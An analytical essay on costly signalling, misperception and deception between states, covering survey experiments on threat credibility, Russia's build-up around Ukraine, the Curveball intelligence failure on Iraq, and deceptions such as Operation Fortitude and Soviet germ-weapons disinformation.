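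Quek set the cost of the signal at 2, on a scale of 0 to 10, so that in theory only determined senders would send it. Receivers who reasoned as the theory assumes should have believed anyone who sent it. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of those who received one in the online game and 56% at MIT, though they should have had little effect.

In December 2017 Quek tested more kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat's cost to Country X was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Each person then rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

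Besides sunk costs and tied hands, Quek tested two kinds of cost he had added to Fearon's list. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fall on the sender over time whatever happens. Reducible costs fall on the sender up front, but the sender can recover at least part of them by carrying out the threat. For example, a government that evacuates civilians from a border pays for the evacuation now but would lose fewer people in a war.

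| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and tightly tied hands made the threat more credible, but weaker versions of these signals did not. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. For installment costs, the difference in credibility between no cost and a high cost was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at both low and high levels.

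Quek suggests this may help explain why gestures that require little sacrifice sometimes work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, received this report and other alarming ones just before he proposed a settlement.

The results call for caution because the wording may have influenced participants about as much as the cost did. In the table's first column, where the cost is 0, all four descriptions amount to the same free threat, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the effect of a high cost in every experiment except the one on reducible costs. The participants were also outsiders judging two imaginary countries, with nothing to lose if they were wrong.

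Other experiments have been more favorable to the theory. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, questioned members of the Israeli parliament, who are closer to the people the theory describes. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how determined the politicians thought a state was, as they did for the public. But how far the politicians believed the signals varied with their general views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. Four survey experiments in the dissertation *Do Costly Signals Matter?* also gave the theory considerable support.

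The kind of signal may matter as well as its cost. In a survey experiment, Kim (2022, *Quick on the Draw*) found that Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as evidence of hostility but were sceptical of conciliatory gestures. This gives reason to doubt that costly signals of restraint would work, including those that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers for a United States with powerful AI.

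### The psychological objection

Critics of the rationalist view object that receivers often don't see the signal the sender thinks it sent. A costly action can inform a rival only if the rival notices it and sees why a bluffer would not have taken it. In Quek's 2016 experiments, the senders behaved much as the theory predicts, but the receivers did not.

Yarhi-Milo looked for the same problem in more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Her findings fitted a theory of selective attention better than either of two rationalist alternatives. According to that theory, leaders may overlook actions that require a rival to make a real sacrifice and give more weight to vivid impressions, especially from meeting the rival's leaders in person.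 Leaders who already distrust a rival will tend to explain away even a concession that requires such a sacrifice, as a trick or a response to economic pressures.

Rationalists can reply that much of this is compatible with Bayes' rule, since officials who start with different beliefs about a rival needn't agree after seeing the same costly act. Yarhi-Milo accepts this, but thinks the real test is whether people who begin with the same belief and the same degree of doubt respond alike, and whether contrary evidence at least makes them less confident. This is hard to establish from archives because officials seldom record how sure they were before and after each report.

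The reply is less convincing against Quek's games, where receivers knew little about the senders beyond the senders' actions. It works better as an explanation of why receivers have so little good evidence, since even a receiver who notices everything can't learn much from a threat that a bluffer would also have made.

### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

In late 2021 Russia massed more than 100,000 troops around Ukraine, for the second time that year. It had announced a withdrawal after the first build-up, in the spring, and had not invaded. In December it published draft treaties that would have stopped NATO, the Western military alliance, from expanding further. A government bluffing to win concessions might have done all of this, and so might a government preparing to invade. Such a bluff works only if it looks like preparation for war, so counting troops could not show whether Russia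 meant to invade.

The American and British governments concluded that President Putin was preparing to invade. According to Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, American agencies reached this view only after they obtained specific intelligence about Moscow's plans. Armies draw up many plans they never use, but a secret plan is still better evidence than a visible deployment. A bluffing state wants its rival to see the threat and has less need to prepare in secret to carry it out.

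In January 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that foreign warnings of imminent war were causing panic. French intelligence tended to doubt that Russia would invade. France's chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, said after the invasion that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be enormously costly and had thought that Russia had other options. The French were right that the war would be costly, but they wrongly assumed that Putin expected this too. Russian leaders made a similar mistake in 1904, when they assumed that Japan shared their view of the odds.

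Bick and Potter recall that, days before invading Ukraine, Putin told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull troops back. A leader who hopes to win by threats wants to look ready to fight, but may prefer to look harmless after choosing war. Quek found a related pattern in China's signals before its wars in Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. China's incentives to show resolve changed once it had decided to fight.

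Bick and Potter argue that analysts should nonetheless take leaders more seriously when they describe their long-term aims. In the summer of 2021, Putin published a long essay on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians, which alarmed American officials but did not persuade them that an invasion was imminent. Bick and Potter accept that it has often been reasonable to discount such statements. But their main examples are statements that leaders later acted on, and without a count of the threats that came to nothing, it is hard to know how much more weight such statements deserve.

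From late 2021 the US government published an unusual amount of its intelligence, including troop estimates and warnings that Russia might stage an attack on its own side as a pretext for invading Ukraine. It withheld the sources, so other governments largely had to take its word, and its claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had been false. A sceptical ally could therefore see the warnings as little more than claims the US could have made whether or not they were true.

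Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Publishing the intelligence had not deterred Putin or convinced everyone in Paris and Kyiv. It probably made Russia's pretexts less believable, because Washington had described the tactic in advance, and it gave allied governments more time to prepare sanctions. Its contribution to their unity is harder to judge, because the invasion itself settled the argument over Russia's intentions. If Putin had not invaded, nobody outside Moscow could have told whether the disclosures had stopped him or the warnings had been wrong.

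## The view that organisations cause the error

Leaders seldom see raw evidence about a rival. Collectors gather it, analysts interpret it, and managers decide what goes into the summaries that leaders read. The evidence can change at every step, even if everyone is honest. Agencies tend to look for what they are equipped to count. They also guard the identity of their sources, so the people who judge a report may know little about who supplied it. And officials learn which conclusions their superiors welcome. A leader can therefore get a false picture of a rival even if the leader is unbiased and the rival isn't trying to deceive anyone.

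### What leaders and intelligence services look at

In her theory of selective attention, Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to judge a rival's intentions from their own theories and vivid personal impressions, but she expects intelligence services to judge them mostly from what they know about the rival's weapons. These services spend most of their effort on the rival's armed forces because they can count weapons and track them over the years, and they have no equally dependable way to read intentions.

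Yarhi-Milo tested this against two rationalist theories. According to the capabilities thesis, observers infer a rival's intentions from changes in its military strength. According to the behaviour thesis, they rely on other costly actions, such as invading a weaker country or withdrawing from it, signing an arms control treaty, or joining a binding international institution. Neither theory gives much reason to expect leaders and intelligence services to use different evidence. In each case, she checked whether assessments changed when the relevant evidence did, and whether officials cited that evidence as their reason.

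In Britain in the 1930s, Neville Chamberlain, Robert Vansittart and the military chiefs used quite different evidence to judge Germany's intentions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 from Hitler's writings and speeches that he meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. The military chiefs judged the danger of war mainly by the pace of German rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Chamberlain changed his mind in March 1939, when Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands and broke a promise he had made to Chamberlain personally.

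President Carter's advisers disagreed about the same Soviet actions. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia in 1978 as part of a larger design, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw it as opportunism. Carter sided with Brzezinski only after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He took the invasion as a personal betrayal because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June. Vance still thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. The American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions from the military balance. Agencies that thought the Soviets were confident in their strength expected more aggression than those that thought them weaker.

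Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as almost a friend. By the middle of 1988 he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, believed that Soviet aims had changed. They cited acts that required sacrifice, especially the withdrawal from Afghanistan, as well as their impressions of the Soviet leaders. The same acts didn't persuade Caspar Weinberger, who had been defence secretary until 1987. Intelligence analysts didn't revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

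The capabilities thesis fits how the intelligence services judged intentions in all three cases, but not how the leaders did. The behaviour thesis explains some of the leaders' changes of mind, but not why colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the same costly act. *Summary and Implications*, the last chapter of Yarhi-Milo's book, adds a third rival theory based on the adversary's military doctrine, which also did worse than hers.

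Yarhi-Milo didn't try to establish who had judged the rival correctly. In hindsight, Reagan's trust in Gorbachev looks far better founded than Chamberlain's in Hitler, so a strong personal impression is a poor guide by itself. Counting weapons can also mislead, because analysts sometimes assumed hostile intentions when they forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecasts as evidence of those intentions.

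Her British evidence is weaker on the organisational point, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the military chiefs had less reason to study Hitler's aims. In the two American cases, leaders made little use of the formal estimates when they judged Soviet intentions, so the agencies' fixation on weapons can't have done much to mislead them. Iraq is a better test of whether distorted evidence can reach leaders.

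### From Curveball to the October 2002 estimate

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and said it was making them in mobile facilities. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no biological stockpiles or mobile laboratories. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by the WMD Commission, the official inquiry into the failure, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

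An earlier mistake made this one more likely. Before the Gulf War of 1991, analysts thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but it later admitted to producing 30,165. They had also underestimated its nuclear programme. After this they were wary of treating a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had nothing, but until 2000 they said only that it could have biological weapons or could soon resume making them.

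The change came with Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told Germany's intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile units to make biological agents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the Germans passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). They would not give the Americans direct access to him and said he refused to speak to Americans.

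Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from the source known as Curveball. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its report, describes how the DIA's collectors saw themselves as a mere conduit and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. Analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but a well-informed liar can pass both tests. The collectors did not try to find out whether he had the access he claimed, why he was talking or whether a hostile service controlled him, although this was their job.

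Several people did have doubts, as the commission's chronology shows.

| When | Who had doubts | Why | Where the doubts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Pentagon official on loan to the CIA, who met Curveball | He seemed hung over, and he spoke excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none | The official told CIA colleagues informally; supervisors got an email about it on 4 February 2003 |
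| Early 2001 | His German handlers | He was "out of control" and they could not find him | The CIA's weapons analysts knew, but analysts at other agencies did not |
| 2001 | Two foreign services | Images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile units used | Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service that received his reports | His accounts were inconsistent and some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | The service still backed his reports officially, and CIA analysts kept their confidence in him |
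| Autumn 2002 | A German representative, at lunch with a CIA division chief | Curveball had had a breakdown and might be inventing things | The chief recalled telling three CIA offices, but he assumed there were other good sources |
| 19 December 2002 | The division's group chief | Nobody had vetted him, and he became less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany | A CIA weapons analyst defended him at a meeting and apparently won |

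At the December meeting, the analyst argued that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The group chief replied that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the site, and that he could have found some of the details in published material. The analyst doubted that the group chief knew Curveball's reports well enough to judge them. The next day the Germans again refused access to Curveball but allowed the US government to use his information publicly.

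The estimate gave its readers little chance to see how weak its evidence for mobile facilities was. It attributed the claim to multiple sources, but apart from Curveball's reports there was only one report from each of three other people. One of the three was connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but had not recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Analysts also described Curveball as "credible", by which they apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they trusted the man.

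Nearly all the reports came from one untested man, Curveball. A policymaker unaware of this could not know to give the repeated claims less weight. Even the CIA division chief thought the warning over lunch was not very important, because he could not imagine that the case depended so heavily on Curveball.

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims about mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. He had been trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but nobody told him about the doubts about Curveball or the notice about the exile source. The officials involved later gave conflicting accounts of why the warnings about Curveball had not reached him. In May 2003 the CIA described two captured trailers as probable mobile weapons plants, but the Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA did not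 withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

### How the belief survived contrary evidence

Jervis's explanation is still needed alongside the organisational account. Analysts gave Curveball's story extra weight because it fitted what they already believed, and they attributed contrary evidence to Iraq's skill at deception. In one CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker, the author wrote that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors showed that the mobile units were well hidden.

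A search that finds nothing can't make hidden laboratories more likely. If an analyst is 80% sure that they exist and thinks a search would miss real ones nine times in ten, a fruitless search should lower her estimate to 78%. If a search would miss them only half the time, her estimate should fall to 67%. An analyst who believes that Iraq is practising deception has good reason to lower her estimate only slightly, but she should still lower it.

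Most agencies made a similar mistake about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. They thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Tubes of exactly the same size and material had gone into rockets that Iraq declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new ones were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The Survey Group later concluded rockets were the best explanation.

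A routine check would have exposed a third piece of evidence as forged. In early October 2002 the US government obtained documents about a supposed Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA still had not evaluated them in January 2003, when President George W. Bush cited a British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as they received copies. One document dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

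### Why Saddam Hussein left his arsenal in doubt

Better procedures would have exposed Curveball but not revealed what weapons Iraq had. The Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein at first meant to keep part of his biological programme after the Gulf War. When UN inspections proved more intrusive than he had expected, he had the stocks secretly destroyed in 1991. Iraq then hid its main production plant and its past work until the mid-1990s. It had destroyed the evidence that could have cleared it, and few people had reason to believe its denials. According to the WMD Commission, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop work on weapons and destroy them.

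Some of the doubt about Iraq's weapons was useful to Saddam Hussein. Drawing on interviews with Saddam and other captured officials, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted the United Nations to believe that Iraq had disarmed, so that it would lift sanctions, but wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988, to fear that it had not. These aims conflicted, because anything that proved to the inspectors that Iraq had disarmed would also have shown Iran that he was weak.

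In *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of Britain's official inquiry into the war, Jervis (2017) calls this a "bizarre double game". He doubts that more inspections could have proved that Iraq had disarmed, though they would have come closer. He adds that Washington and London made no serious effort to assure Saddam that he would stay in power if he gave up his weapons, so Saddam had less to gain from openness than they supposed. Saddam also intended to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so the agencies were closer to the truth about his long-term aims than about his arsenal.

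### Political pressure or too much confidence

The most serious charge is that the agencies told the White House what it wanted to hear. The WMD Commission found no evidence of this, and every analyst it questioned on the point denied that political pressure had changed a judgment. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington research institute, objected that the commissioners could have done more, even within a mandate deliberately limited to the intelligence agencies' performance, and that their report left open whether the White House had caused the problem by pushing too hard. The analysts' denials are also limited evidence, because few people would admit to bending a judgment, and someone who has absorbed what superiors want may not notice doing it.

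The timing counts against political pressure as the main cause of the error about biological weapons. Curveball's reports began to raise the official assessment in 2000, a year before Bush took office. British analysts made very similar errors about Iraq, although they could have been responding to similar pressure from their own government. Jervis also notes that agencies in both countries correctly judged that Saddam had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be hard to govern after him. Leaders in both countries disregarded these conclusions, which did not help the case for war.

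That last point supports a different criticism, that the intelligence did not cause the war. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on an international relations blog, relays claims that neither Bush non his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it. Without vouching for every detail, the post argues that intelligence failures cannot be blamed for the decision to invade. Even so, an honest error in the estimate could have helped leaders persuade others.

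In his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis argued that the agencies' main conclusion, that Iraq had active weapons programmes, was plausible on the evidence they had. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them to the opposite view. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden programmes and obstructed inspectors. Jervis later wrote that if Iraq had turned out to have active programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies had overstated their certainty or the reliability of their sources.

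The commission agreed that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, but criticised analysts for letting a hypothesis become a presumption and then looking for proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes a similar finding from Britain's Chilcot inquiry, that officials had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

Jervis thought politics played some part. In the last month before the war, Saddam finally cooperated with the inspectors, who found no programmes, yet neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered. From his study of the American side, Jervis conjectured that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they said, and had largely stopped doing serious, unbiased work. If he was right, politics did more to stop the agencies from correcting the estimate than to produce it.

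### Can reform prevent such failures?

The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence will remain ambiguous however an agency is organised and each remedy brings errors of its own. If analysts always assume the worst, governments waste money, may provoke the rival and eventually stop listening. A permanent devil's advocate becomes a ritual that people learn to discount. Competing agencies let leaders pick the answer they prefer, but merging the agencies removes useful dissent.

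Making a warning system more sensitive can make its warnings less reliable. Suppose a rival plans an attack in 10 out of 100 crises. An agency detects 8 of the 10 and raises 9 false alarms in the other 90, so nearly half its warnings are right. After a disaster, it lowers its standard of proof. It now detects 9 of the 10 but raises 36 false alarms, so only one warning in five is right. Leaders who notice this may start to ignore warnings, including the extra correct one gained by lowering the standard.

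Iraq fits Betts's argument well. Analysts who had missed much of Saddam's arsenal before 1991 became so determined not to repeat the mistake that they wrongly concluded the arsenal still existed.

The WMD commissioners were more hopeful. They made 74 recommendations and told Bush that dramatic change was the best hope of preventing future failures. They wanted the new Director of National Intelligence to use his full powers to integrate the 15 agencies, and policymakers to press analysts, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", to explain what they didn't know and what else might be true. The Carnegie Endowment replied that nobody could tell whether the agencies needed more pushing, since too much pushing might have caused the failure. The commissioners argued that sharp questions about the evidence are not politicisation. The distinction is sound, but analysts who know which answer a leader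 prefers may find it hard to tell questioning from pressure.

Reformers have a better answer in smaller repairs, which do not reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. An agency can withdraw every report from a source it has found to be lying. It can tell readers how many people a claim comes from and whether its own officers have met them. If such checks halved the false alarms in the example, from 9 to between 4 and 5, without causing the agency to miss any real attack, almost two-thirds of the warnings would be right.

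Betts accepted that modest improvements were possible but doubted that they would ever make warnings dependable. He wanted governments to choose policies that could survive an intelligence failure. In 2002 that would have meant asking whether invading Iraq would still be worthwhile if the country had no weapons of mass destruction.

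## How much planted evidence can do

Curveball told the Americans his story for reasons of his own, not on behalf of a rival, and analysts accepted it largely because they already thought Iraq had the weapons. A government that plants evidence can choose the story, the channel and the moment, so it ought to deceive more effectively than a lone fabricator. Historians disagree about whether a skilful deceiver can give a rival a new false belief or only encourage one the rival already holds.

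### Making a rival certain or confused

The American scholars Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig sorted military deceptions by their intended effect. A misleading, or M-type, deception makes the victim "very certain and very wrong", a phrase quoted in War on the Rocks. An ambiguity-increasing, or A-type, deception presents so many possibilities that the victim hesitates or spreads its forces thinly. According to the army manual quoted in Federation of American Scientists' *Military deception*, a confused commander may put off a decision until it is too late to matter.

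Misleading a rival gains an attacker more than confusing it, but is riskier. Suppose a defender divides ten reserve divisions among five coasts according to how likely it thinks a landing is on each. If it thinks all five are equally likely, it puts two divisions on each. If it is 80% sure of one wrong coast, it puts eight there and half a division on each of the others, so the attacker faces half a division instead of two. But if the defender discovers that the story about that coast is false, it can rule that coast out and put two and a half divisions on each of the other four, which leaves the attacker worse off than if it had only spread confusion.

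American planners have a maxim, Magruder's principle, that it is easier to make an enemy keep a belief than to change it. The principle is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 repeatedly marched the same troops in view of a Union commander who already tended to think he was outnumbered.

Bayes' rule gives some support to the maxim. Suppose a victim thinks a planted report is four times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false. The report would take a victim who was 70% sure of the claim to 90%, but one who was 10% sure only to 31%. A deceiver who confirms an existing belief is mostly protecting it from correction. Suppose the first victim then receives a genuine report that is six times as likely to appear if the claim is false. Without the planted report, the genuine one would have cut the victim's estimate from 70% to 28%. After the planted report,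 it cuts the estimate from 90% to only 61%.

### Stalin and the German cover stories

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million men. It could not hide an army of that size, and Stalin received warnings for months. Barton Whaley counted more than 80 in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), and Defense Media Network cites a count of 87. The warnings came from Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Japan, from Churchill and Roosevelt, and from a German soldier who deserted the day before the attack. When the firing began, border guards radioed for instructions, and headquarters told them they must be insane.

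Khrushchev and others blamed Stalin for refusing to believe that Hitler would attack. According to *Book Reviews*, a review of Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa*, Whaley argued instead that a deliberate German campaign had disguised Hitler's intentions.

The Germans could not hide the troops, so they spread false explanations for them. In one story the divisions were resting and training in the east, out of reach of British bombers, before an invasion of Britain. In another they were a precaution against a Soviet attack. The most damaging story was that Hitler meant to extort concessions and would issue an ultimatum before any fighting. Weapons and Warfare describes Soviet intelligence reports that predicted both war and blackmail. If Hitler was planning blackmail, war might never come, and Stalin badly wanted to believe this because he doubted that his army could stand up to the German one.

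The ultimatum story weakened the visible evidence of an attack. Suppose an observer thinks an attack is 20% likely and then learns that the rival has massed troops on the border. If he thinks the chance of seeing this is 90% before an attack and 10% otherwise, his estimate rises to 69%. But if he thinks the rival may be preparing to blackmail him, he might raise the 10% to 50%, and his estimate of an attack then rises only to 31%.

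As with Russia's build-up around Ukraine, more reports of German troops could not show why the troops were there, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of how good Stalin's evidence was. He needed a report that would not also fit a German plan to win concessions by threatening to attack. Some sources gave him dates for an attack, but several of those dates passed without one.

Stalin was also sure that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union until he had dealt with Britain. CIA's *Review What Stalin Knew*, on a 2005 book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, treats this as a preconception that German deception encouraged. The deception supposedly included two letters from Hitler, though a reviewer for HistoryNet thought Murphy's brief treatment of them raised more questions than it answered. To avoid provoking Germany, Stalin let its aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into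 Soviet territory, so his mistaken belief helped the Germans gather accurate intelligence.

Stalin knew that some of his intelligence was false but not which parts, so he dismissed whatever he preferred not to believe as disinformation. Planted reports can therefore do damage even when the victim suspects them, because they give him an excuse to reject genuine ones.

Murphy blamed the disaster on Stalin's personality and the system he had built, and few subordinates did want to contradict Stalin. But the British, who had no reason to fear his temper, also dismissed talk of a showdown in the east at first, as wishful thinking. That supports Whaley, at least partly. Stalin already believed that Hitler would avoid a war on two fronts, but the Germans had to invent the ultimatum that let him keep believing it while three million men assembled on his border.

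### Fortitude and the army that did not exist

By 1944 the Germans knew that the Allies would invade Western Europe, but not where. The Allied deception plan, Bodyguard, at first added to their uncertainty. doc.surf's *Military deception* lists Norway, the Balkans and southern France among the threatened landing places, along with Normandy and the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France nearest to England. Later the deceivers tried to convince the Germans that the landing would be at Calais. Daniel and Herbig call the first kind of deception A-type and the second M-type.

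Fortitude was the part of Bodyguard that covered Norway and Calais. For Calais, the Allies invented the First United States Army Group, based in south-east England under General George Patton, whom the Germans respected. On paper, it combined imaginary units with real ones that were going to Normandy. Dummy landing craft and false radio traffic made it detectable from a distance, but Germany's supposed spies in Britain, controlled by the British security service, MI5, supplied most of the detail. The best known was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo, who reported to the Germans on behalf of more than twenty invented sub-agents. He and a Polish officer, Roman Czerniawski, sent in scraps such as unit badges and train movements. German analysts assembled the army from these scraps, and people tend to trust conclusions they have worked out for themselves.

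By the time of the landings, German intelligence credited the Allies with around 80 divisions in Britain, when they had about 50.

German commanders already had good reasons to expect a landing near Calais, which offered the shortest crossing and the most direct route to Germany. Fortitude became most useful after 6 June, when the landings in Normandy might have been expected to change their minds. Anyone who thought that Patton's army group was still waiting in Kent could take Normandy for a diversion, whereas the true size of the Allied force would have shown that it was the invasion. On 9 June Pujol sent a long message arguing that Normandy was a diversion. The German high command halted armoured units that were due to go there, though historians dispute whether his message was the reason, and much of the German army near Calais stayed in place for weeks.

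The invented army group and the invented ultimatum each gave the victim a new false fact that made the true evidence fit what he already expected. This qualifies Magruder's principle, because planted evidence can produce a new belief. The Germans had never heard of the First United States Army Group until the Allies created it, but they believed in it because it supported what they already thought.

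The British were reading German signals, so they could see which stories had reached Berlin and which had failed, and adjust the next message. The Germans had lacked this advantage in 1941, and few deceivers have had it since. The British also needed very little from the Germans, who only had to leave their divisions where they were, and the story had to last for weeks rather than years.

Surviving German intelligence maps and estimates show the false units, so the evidence that the Germans believed in them is unusually good. How long the deception delayed German divisions is less certain. Some would have arrived late even without Pujol's reports, because Allied bombers had wrecked the railways and bridges leading to Normandy and German generals had been arguing since before the landings about where to keep their tanks.

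### The germ-weapons programme that had ended

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive germ-weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted the facilities to other uses. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and other states. The treaty forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but Washington and Moscow had removed on-site inspection from the British draft, so neither could check on the other.

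In the same period the Soviet Union decided to greatly expand its own biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement for a congressional hearing (Leitenberg, 2014), dates the approval to the end of 1971. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities besides its main test site. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

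Leitenberg describes an operation that the FBI and the US Army had run since 1965 to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, its managers used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the initiative "incomprehensibly foolish". Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identified one of the channels as Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) who was secretly working for the Americans.

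Nixon's decision was a real sacrifice, but the agents' reports gave the Soviets a reason to discount it. Suppose a Soviet official thinks it 50% likely that the Americans will really stop. He thinks there is a 90% chance that they will dismantle their plants if they are stopping, and a 30% chance if they are only moving the work elsewhere. Seeing the plants dismantled raises his estimate to 75%. If a trusted agent then falsely reports a secret programme, and the official thinks such a report is four times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't, his estimate falls to 43%, which is lower than before the plants were dismantled.

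It is unclear whether anything like this happened in Moscow. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme (2012). According to the Federation of American Scientists' review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they called the disinformation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a more specific suggestion, that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. The newspaper makes a firmer claim in its own summary, that Soviet officials at minimum appear to have made more anthrax because of the false belief.

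Two years later Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists, that the disinformation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists six factors behind the decision, none of them American disinformation. These statements do not quite contradict the book, because a false report could have encouraged officials to make more anthrax within a programme they would have built anyway.

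Zilinskas's six factors suggest that the Soviets would have built it. The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928, so it already had laboratories and officials who wanted to keep them. Its large civilian biotechnology industry could serve as cover, and its leaders expected to keep the work secret. The generals habitually copied new Western technology, thought that the military balance favoured the United States, and had fought border clashes with China in 1969. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of official support for Trofim Lysenko's false genetics, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He is supposed to have said that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the committee about the military uses of the new biology.

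A report of a secret American programme would have helped Ovchinnikov's case, but he had other material. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. In Moscow, publication would usually have meant official approval, and Soviet readers may have assumed the same of Washington. Before 1969 the American programme also had contracts with 73 educational institutions and 181 companies, which made it easy to claim that the work had moved there.

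It is also unclear who in Moscow believed the claim. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had briefed all of them about a continuing American programme, though some thought the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American germ-weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas nonetheless thinks that the heads of the KGB and GRU had enough raw intelligence to know the Americans had stopped, but may not have passed this on. If he is right, Soviet agencies used the threat to persuade others, and an American lie was merely one more argument they could use.

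No available document settles the question. The Soviet military's papers on the programme are still secret. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg had, from 1986 to 1992, never mention the disinformation, but they were written at least fifteen years after the messages. By then officials were discussing how to hide or cut back the programme, and had little need to explain why their predecessors had expanded it. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearances to know about decisions at the top.

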